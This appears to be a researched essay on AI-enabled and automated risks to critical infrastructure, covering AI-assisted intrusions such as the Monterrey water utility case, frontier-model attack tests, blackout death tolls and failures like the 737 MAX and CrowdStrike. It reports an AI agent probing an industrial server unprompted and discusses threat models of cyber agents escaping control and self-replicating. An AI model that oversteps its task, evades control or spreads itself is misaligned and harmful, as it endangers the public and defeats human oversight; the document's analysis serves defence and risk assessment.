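The NCSC says attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The use of old weaknesses fits the NCSC's figures from before the surge. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity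 problem many organizations already had'*.

In late November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people in Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the investigation was not finished. The department took a range of services offline, but payments continued as normal and it found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal details, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

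### What digital attacks have cost

The most famous destructive attacks happened before language models could help with them. In 2017 two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, travelled around the world and together did more than $14 billion in damage. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives that total, citing a book by the journalist Andy Greenberg. Each program was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt to what it found. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused about $10 billion of the damage. That is ten times the threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, though much of it was lost business rather than damaged property.

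Digital attacks have caused far fewer deaths. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but it found no difference in mortality.

Attacks on hospitals have done more harm. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The true toll was presumably higher, because the estimate leaves out everyone with other insurance. But it covers six years and many attacks, and no single attack came close to fifty deaths. The figure is also a statistical estimate, since doctors can rarely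 say that a particular patient would have lived if the computers had worked. In 2025, however, a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

The losses have been mostly financial for several reasons. Most computers hold records and money, and breaking one rarely injures anybody. Staff can go back to paper, restore files from backups, and send patients to another hospital. Most criminals also want to be paid, and mass deaths would bring them a lot of police attention without any more money.

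These protections could fail together. Sending patients elsewhere works only if other hospitals are still running, and working on paper works better for a few days than for a few months. A digital attack would be most likely to kill many people if it disabled essential services over a wide area for a long time, for instance by reaching the systems that control power or water. Digital attacks already have smaller physical effects. The Korea Times reported that in November 2026 some British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight because of hacks on software that supermarkets use across Europe.

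### The case for worrying about military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, argue that this record could get worse without superintelligence. They are concerned with military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks for a state with no human involvement. They compare losing control of an armed robot to an industrial accident, because the robot would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software needs neither and can copy itself.

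They argue that by 2025, AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack with little or no human help. The tools were weakest at deciding what to do once inside, and the main remaining task was to combine them into one reliable system. States have reasons to build one, in their view, because threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a strong way to coerce it. Small countries without nuclear weapons might also want a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their government. Competition would then push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly. If an agent escaped, it could spread copies or pieces of itself across many countries and replace any that defenders removed.

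The claim about ability has held up well. In 2025 the two researchers had to infer from trends that agents would learn to manage a whole attack, and the results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy have since provided much of the missing evidence. But those results came from some of the best models in the world, so they support the claim that superintelligence is unnecessary but don't show that a system of modest ability would be enough.

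It is less certain that AI systems can replicate themselves. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues used 86 tasks to test the skills this requires, which include obtaining resources, copying a model out of its developer's systems, running it elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least sometimes on most types of task, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but newer models would very likely do better.

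An AI model that copies itself needs somewhere to run as well as the ability to spread. The largest models require expensive specialised computers, whose owners tend to notice unauthorised use. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without timely detection. This shows that a model's files could be moved unseen, but running the model for months would leave many more traces. They also concede that a model split between distant machines would be slow, but call this an engineering hurdle. A smaller model would be easier to hide but less capable. Perhaps the best reply on their side is that a model could write and release a simple program like NotPetya instead of spreading itself.

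The argument about states is plausible but not conclusive. A government that wants to coerce an enemy needs to be able to call off the attack, and a program that nobody can recall might damage its owner's power stations. But states have been reckless before. NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread far beyond Ukraine, its apparent target. As of 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of the kind Dubber and Lazar describe.

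The biggest gap in the paper's argument is between showing that an agent could spread and showing that it could kill many people. The paper borrows a definition of catastrophe whose lower end is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed well over 200,000 people, but its main evidence of damage is the $14 billion from 2017. An agent that lasted for years in millions of office computers could be extremely expensive but kill few people. To kill many, it would have to get into equipment that people's lives depend on and overcome the staff and safety devices there.

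Dubber and Lazar also argue that brittleness is less likely to stop such agents from working on computer networks than on a battlefield, because network data arrives in standard formats that software can interpret much more easily. They doubt that a ban would help, since cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and a state that disclosed its methods to inspectors would make them useless. Their proposals include dividing networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls and offline records. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals, so they are worth adopting even if one rejects much of the argument.

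### Weaker models and stronger defences

WannaCry had no intelligence, so even a program with very little ability can cause expensive damage. But it used a powerful tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and few attackers can get a tool like that. Someone with great skill had found the underlying flaw, and a crude program could then exploit it hundreds of thousands of times. Similarly, a frontier model might find a serious flaw once, and much weaker software could then exploit it until enough people had installed a fix.

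In AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on short tasks that both models could solve reliably. Safeguards hardly slowed the tests.

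A cheap model that completes a third of an attack is still useful to a criminal who can do the rest, or who is content with the easiest victims. For now, weaker models probably increase the number of ordinary attacks more than they increase the damage of the worst one. That may change, as Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the developer Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, but two weeks gives defenders little time.

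Defenders can use the same tools. Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, and a software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it for every customer. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that AI can also help detect intruders and automate the response. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a head start of several months over attackers who rely on open models.

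A fix protects only the machines that receive it, though. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect or replace internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor. A company with modern software can mostly do this if it puts in the effort, but it is much harder in sectors such as energy, where ITPro reports that many old systems were never meant to be connected to the internet.

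## Attacks on power, water and industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, run pumps and switch power in plants and networks. Engineers also call them operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology in offices. Hacking them is the most direct way to turn a digital attack into physical harm, though attackers have rarely managed to do much damage.

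In a simple industrial control system, such as a water tower's, a sensor measures the water level in the tank. A small computer called a programmable logic controller compares the reading with a *setpoint*, the level that operators want, and starts a pump if the water is too low. In the control room, supervisory software shows readings from many controllers and lets operators change the setpoints.

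The more dangerous plants add protection that works separately from the normal controls, such as a safety system that shuts the process down when the pressure gets too high. Some protection contains no computer, such as a relief valve with a spring that gives way at a set pressure. Staff can usually also switch off the automation and run the equipment by hand.

An office can restart its computers overnight, but a waterworks has to keep running, so its operators tend to put off updates that might interrupt service. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected network traffic, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, so even a failed attack might stop something important. However, while most offices run much the same software, each plant has its own layout and quirks, so an attack that works on one plant may have no effect on another.

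### From getting in to doing damage

To cause serious harm, an attacker has to get into the control system, understand the physical process it runs, produce a physical effect, and overcome the safety devices and staff that would limit that effect. The later steps require much more skill than the earlier ones.

Attackers can often get in easily because many controllers are reachable from the internet. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 44% of respondents named such devices as a way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, writes that plant operators used to consider an obscure device fairly safe because nobody was likely to find it by chance. AI-enabled scanning has ended that assumption, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

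Understanding the process is much harder. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and most were ordinary phishing and ransomware. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the few attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. Russian military hackers spent months learning how substations' control systems made decisions before attacking Ukraine's grid in October 2022, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* describes Russian hackers spending a year and a half inside the Ukrainian grid before a 30-minute strike.

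Dragos, an industrial security company, tracked 26 groups that target control systems and found that several with links to governments had begun to map how commands travel through a plant and what they do when they arrive. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to others, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026).

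AI could shorten this stage. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, worries that it can interpret public technical drawings and process manuals, so that any determined activist could learn what once took a government team to work out (TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*). The worry is reasonable, but a manual describes how a machine works in general, and an attacker also needs to know how a particular plant has connected and adjusted it. That information is usually in the plant's own files or known to its engineers.

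An attack on a control system can interrupt a service or break equipment. Stopping a pump may take one command, but to break it an attacker has to keep it running outside its safe limits long enough to damage it without anyone noticing, which usually means deceiving the operators. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly practised on real centrifuges first.

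Very capable attackers have also failed to defeat safety devices. In 2017 intruders got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but a mistake in their code triggered an emergency shutdown of the plant. Dragos later concluded that the hackers who cut power in Kyiv in 2016 had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective equipment, which might have led to lasting damage.

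### What past attacks did

| Attack | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | Destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Staff restored power by hand at substations |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Staff restored power by hand |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | A controller at a pressure-boosting station stopped, but customers kept their water | Staff ran the station by hand |
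| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes | Staff took over by hand |

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated the figure for Stuxnet, and the customer count for 2015 comes from American investigators. None of these attacks is known to have killed anybody. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, did the most lasting damage and needed the most knowledge of its target. The attacks at Aliquippa and Muleshoe needed very little such knowledge and had small effects.

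Such attacks remain uncommon. Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. But 2026 has been worse for water utilities. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that in the six months to October, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

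### Attacks in which AI helped

The best-documented case took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised 11 government organisations and a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse those concerning the utility.

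Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that an AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected. Claude wrote a 17,000-line hacking program based on publicly known techniques and kept improving it during the intrusion. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected to the industrial side. Nobody had told it to look for one, and the attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. Claude identified the server as an important target, researched how to get in, and tried many passwords. They all failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the controls.

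Dragos concluded that the AI had added no new ability to attack industrial systems, but had made them more visible to an intruder who would otherwise have ignored them. It had also done in hours what usually takes days or weeks. A password protected the utility at the critical point, but a similar attempt might succeed against a utility with a weaker one.

The attacker used Claude for the harder part of the work, but some of the work did not require a frontier model. OpenAI said the attacker had used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

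On 19 August 2026 five American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, warned of a campaign against industrial controllers made by Siemens. According to their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), attackers were looking for poorly protected controllers in American energy, water, chemical and food facilities, among others. The attackers used AI to write attack scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies think AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop such scripts.

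The agencies call the threat active rather than theoretical, but they do not report any damage. They assess that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing methods to prepare for disrupting them later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI to get into controllers, but weak evidence that they have learned from AI how to do serious harm once there.

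Three weeks earlier, on 26 and 27 July, a coordinated cyberattack had hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The water plant in the town of Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, so staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept services running although the attack had affected their automated controls, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). On 28 July the state's IT agency said it knew of no active request for residents to change how they used drinking water.

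No official has said publicly that the Minnesota attackers used AI. The state called the attack coordinated because the incidents had similar timing, methods of access and targets, but it could not yet say whether one group was responsible. Researchers at the security company Tenable suspect CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group that American officials blamed for the Aliquippa attack, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). If they are right, the attackers could probably have done this without AI. The attack is worrying mainly because it hit so many utilities at once.

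### Tests in simulators and laboratories

Experiments suggest that the best models could take an attacker further than they did in Monterrey. In October 2026 Frenos, an industrial cybersecurity company, published a study of how well ten unnamed models plan attacks on systems such as power grids and water treatment plants. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos ran 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator.

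Press accounts differ on which of the tested models were at the frontier. Sabin reported that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) took this to mean that the frontier models had done worse than the others. But Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that all six models Frenos tested were frontier models.

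| Models in the Frenos study | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best open-weight model therefore beat half of the frontier models. The large differences in scores are hard to explain without the models' names. Some models may have refused more often, been older, or planned less well. Frenos also measured how many attack paths a model could solve at least once, which can be much higher than its success rate. An attacker who can check a plan before using it may care more about this number.

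The 90% figure is weaker evidence about real attacks than it appears. The researchers gave each model information about the target, the access it started with, the actions it could take and the goal. The model had to put the actions in the right order, and a plan counted as a success if it would have reached the goal in the simulation. Some plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Harry Thomas of Frenos said that a more capable setup could have improved the results, which is plausible, but the company did not test this. The study covers only planning, and Frenos has a commercial interest in people being alarmed by the findings.

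In a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, frontier models went beyond planning attacks and carried them out on an isolated copy of a factory's network that the firm had built in Virginia, with hundreds of devices. Given only the network's boundaries, the models met all eight objectives the company had set. In one run, a model got from the outer defences to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened, as Help Net Security reported.

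This is the strongest public evidence that AI can get through the stages from break-in to physical effect. The defences slowed the models, which often found a way around them. Still, moving a robotic arm is much easier than wrecking a refinery, where an attacker has to understand how temperatures, pressures and chemical reactions affect each other. The laboratory also had no operators on duty to notice a problem and take over by hand. Booz Allen, like Frenos, sells security services.

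The UK AI Security Institute's industrial network requires only seven steps, according to the institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, while its office network requires 32. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the industrial network, but it succeeded there half as often as on the office network.

### How a long outage kills

Most people get through a blackout of a few hours without harm. In a longer one, some people die of cold or heat because they have no heating or air conditioning. Home ventilators and oxygen machines run out of battery. People who run generators indoors can die of carbon monoxide poisoning. Waterworks need electricity to treat and pump water, and hospitals need both water and fuel for their generators. Many deaths caused by blackouts look natural, since a heart attack during a blackout looks much like any other. Researchers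 therefore often estimate *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what they would normally expect.

Even short blackouts can kill many people. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights out* (2012), estimated that the blackout of August 2003, which lasted about a day, caused around 90 excess deaths in New York City. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was also mostly over within a day, and the weather was mild. Press reports linked fewer than ten deaths to it, including several members of one family apparently killed by generator fumes. The true number was probably higher, because such counts leave out deaths that nobody connects with the blackout.

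Cold makes a longer outage far more dangerous. In February 2021 more than 4.5 million Texas homes lost power during a winter storm, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from cold. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths with the usual number and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people, with a range of 426 to 978. Some of those people would have died in the storm even if the power had stayed on.

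Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. The government first reported 64 deaths, but Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) and estimated 4,645 by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The households had gone without electricity for an average of 84 days and without water for 68, and they attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. The hurricane also blocked roads and destroyed homes, so neither estimate isolates the effect of the outage.

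These figures give a rough idea of how large a blackout would have to be to cause mass harm. New York lost about 11 people per million in 2003. At that rate, a day-long summer blackout would have to affect about 4.5 million people to kill fifty, the number in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Puerto Rico lost about 900 per million over five months, a rate at which an outage affecting only 55,000 people could kill fifty. In practice the outage would probably have to be larger, because people in a single blacked-out town could get help from neighboring towns.

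At Puerto Rico's death rate, a power outage would have to affect more than 3 billion people to kill several million, which is how Chin defines a catastrophe. The rate would presumably be higher if a whole continent lost power for months, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from outside, but there is no good evidence on how much higher.

No known cyberattack has caused disruption close to Puerto Rico's. The outages from the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid lasted hours. In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather, according to Dragos. To keep the power off for months, attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, or keep attacking faster than staff could repair the damage.

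*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's of London, 2015) describes a more limited scenario, in which an attack damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the northeastern United States without power, some for weeks. If people died at the same rate as in New York's 2003 blackout, the outage would kill about a thousand people in the first day. However, the attackers would have to break many large machines at once, which nobody has done.

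An attack on a dangerous plant could kill people without a long outage. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, which involved no computer attack, killed thousands of people. The August advisory lists the chemical industry among the most targeted sectors. But an attacker would have to defeat a plant's separate safety devices as well as its normal controls. Bhopal was so deadly partly because several of its safety systems were out of order, so a badly maintained plant may be a greater danger than a well-run one with a few exposed controllers.

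### How far the small attacks could add up

One reason for alarm is the number of weak targets. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve a few thousand people or fewer. Tenable says small utilities typically have little money and no dedicated security staff for their control systems. An AI agent can try to break into all of them with little effort, and it doesn't need advanced skills if a utility has left its systems unprotected. AI may also help people get further who were previously put off by how much they had to learn.

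Detection is poor as well. Only 18% of respondents to the SANS survey were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) also finds that few industrial networks could detect intruders before they disrupted operations. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, concludes that threats usually appear well before attackers reach the industrial equipment, so defenders who detect them often have time to act. If AI cuts that time from months to minutes, as in Booz Allen's fastest run, defenders who rely on people to notice intruders will be too late.

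People who are less worried can point out that the small size of these utilities also limits the damage. Breaking the water system in a town of 3,000 affects only those 3,000 people, and the staff can often run it by hand. Each town also has its own workers, so many towns can recover at once, and thirty attacks in Minnesota did not take thirty times as long to deal with as one. Motive also limits the harm, because criminals mostly want to be paid, and TechTarget suggests that governments hold back partly because the other side could do the same to them.

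The calmer view seems right about water, because water systems are separate and a failure in one does not spread to the others. It is less certain to be right about power, because a failure in one part of a grid can spread to the rest. Manual operation also becomes a weaker defence the longer it has to continue. A small crew can drive between pumping stations for a few days but would struggle to do so for months, and outside specialists could not help every town at once.

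Systems of modest ability would probably make small disruptions more common. They could find exposed controllers and write scripts for them, and people have already caused overflows and shutdowns without AI. Causing a wide outage that lasts months is harder because it takes detailed knowledge of many sites and a way past protection that works independently of the controls. The Frenos and Booz Allen results suggest that the best models are becoming useful for some of this, but neither test involved keeping a real system down while its staff tried to restore it.

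Much of the defence does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. On 28 July CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its British, Australian and Canadian counterparts advised operators to isolate their vital systems, and CISA urged them to practise running essential services by hand or by other means. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they could have without it.

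Operators are also giving attackers new ways in by connecting AI to the controls. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were testing AI for automation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the controls, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. An attacker who took over such a connection could change a setpoint to a value the equipment cannot safely handle. Hoffman recommends that plants reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how quickly any value can change, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. These checks would also catch many of an AI's own mistakes.

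## Automated control without an attacker: grids, aircraft, vehicles and nuclear warning

A wrong control setting does the same damage whether a hacker enters it or the plant's own software calculates it. A system with almost no intelligence might therefore do great harm if it can change what dangerous equipment does without a person's approval, acts faster than people can intervene, and runs in many places at once.

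The argument has four premises:

1. Some automated systems have authority over equipment that can kill people.
2. Ordinary errors, such as a bad sensor reading or a coding mistake, can make these systems issue harmful commands.
3. The harm can happen before anyone notices the error, understands it and stops it.
4. Many machines can contain the same error because they run the same software.

The premises about authority and error are hard to dispute, and they are enough for a single accident. Speed makes a person less likely to step in, and copying can turn one accident into many. None of the premises is about intelligence. But the argument also works only if nothing else, such as a relief valve, a backup or an alert pilot, stops the harm, and most of the disagreement is about that.

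### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a software fault in Ohio helped cause the largest blackout in North American history. The utility FirstEnergy relied on an alarm program to alert its operators when a line failed or a voltage went outside its limits. Shortly after 2:14 pm the program got stuck on one event, new data piled up behind it, and the alarms stopped. FirstEnergy had no way to warn operators that the alarm program itself had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

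At 2:41 the main computer failed and the stuck program moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the main computer at 3:08 and saw that it was running, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms had come back. The alarms were still down, and the operators first told the technical staff about the problem at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after it began.

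Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned with warnings, which the operators discounted because their own screens showed nothing wrong. Just before 4:06 another major line shut off, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. The final collapse took less than three minutes. About 50 million people lost power, some for four days.

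The alarm program could not control the grid, but it did harm by leaving the people in charge uninformed. Protective relays could disconnect a line when the current and voltage suggested a short circuit. A relay only compares a few measurements with a fixed setting. In under five minutes, relays of one type cut off another thirteen important lines, reacting to overloads as if they were short circuits. The relays worked as their owners had set them. If they had been slower, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to recognise the problem and cut off some customers deliberately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

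The alarm fault was only one of several causes. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that it lay somewhere in about four million lines of code. The article also says investigators put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations rather than to events such as a failed alarm program. That is fair, but one of those decisions was to depend on software that could fail without alerting operators.

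Other blackouts have spread too fast for people to respond. In 2011 a cascade of failures blacked out San Diego in 11 minutes. The federal energy regulator and the reliability council found that the regional coordinator issued no directives in that time (FERC and NERC, 2012). In April 2025 the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of its first large losses of generation, as automatic protection disconnected one power station after another.

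The Iberian blackout officially killed eight people, seven of them in Spain. But *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on that day and the next two (95% interval 28 to 300). It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week, so some of the dead may have been frail people who would otherwise have lived only a few days longer. Even so, the toll was probably above California's threshold of fifty deaths.

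### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing added this program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's heavier engines, fitted in a new position, could tip the nose too far up in some conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. When that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

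This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, also describes a flight the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the fault and told the crew what to do. People could therefore overrule MCAS, but the next day's crew had no third pilot.

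Safety guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. Boeing had test data showing a response time of more than 10 seconds but did not share it with the regulator, according to Courthouse News. Good Morning America reported that the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS and that both crews faced many other alarms at the same time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. Boeing and the FAA both later suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the House committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, according to Roll Call (2020). FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to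 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The FAA later required MCAS to use both sensors.

Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, but the aircraft did not all crash at once because each crash also required a faulty sensor reading. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the unmodified fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators had about three months after that estimate to ground the aircraft before the second crash, but did not do so. Some shared faults leave no time to intervene between the first failure and the next.

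### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's program runs in the most privileged part of the operating system so that malicious software can't easily switch it off. The update made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so it read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

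CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected machines were crashing before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions detected at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Nobody has publicly established that the outage killed anyone, probably because most of the computers did not control dangerous equipment directly and staff could fall back on paper. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines before it reaches the rest.

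These were all conventional programs and devices that followed rules their designers had written, not modern AI systems. The dangers of authority, speed and copying carry over to AI, because they don't depend on how a program arrives at its output. The errors may change, however. A good AI pilot might have compared all the instruments and detected that one sensor was wrong, which MCAS could not do. But engineers could trace the CrowdStrike crash to a particular mistake in the code, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. AI control could therefore fail less often but in ways that are harder to predict and repair.

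### AI systems that already have authority

Companies have started to give AI systems control of industrial processes. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa and a chemical manufacturer let an AI run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such systems were controlling part of a gas-processing plant in Saudi Arabia. These systems directly control industrial equipment, although their abilities are too narrow to plan an attack or write an email.

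There is much less public evidence of AI with authority over national grids or air traffic. Grid companies mostly use it to forecast demand or study new connections. In Britain, the air traffic company NATS and the Alan Turing Institute have been testing AI controllers on a simulation of the country's airspace. In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial plants. The consulting firm Gartner predicted in February 2026 that a badly configured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but there is little public evidence for this.

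A whole fleet of robotaxis can fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had too few workers to handle so many requests at once, so requests backed up and some cars stood still in the street. Stopping is usually the safest thing for one car to do, but many cars stopping at once can block a fire engine. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them got through.

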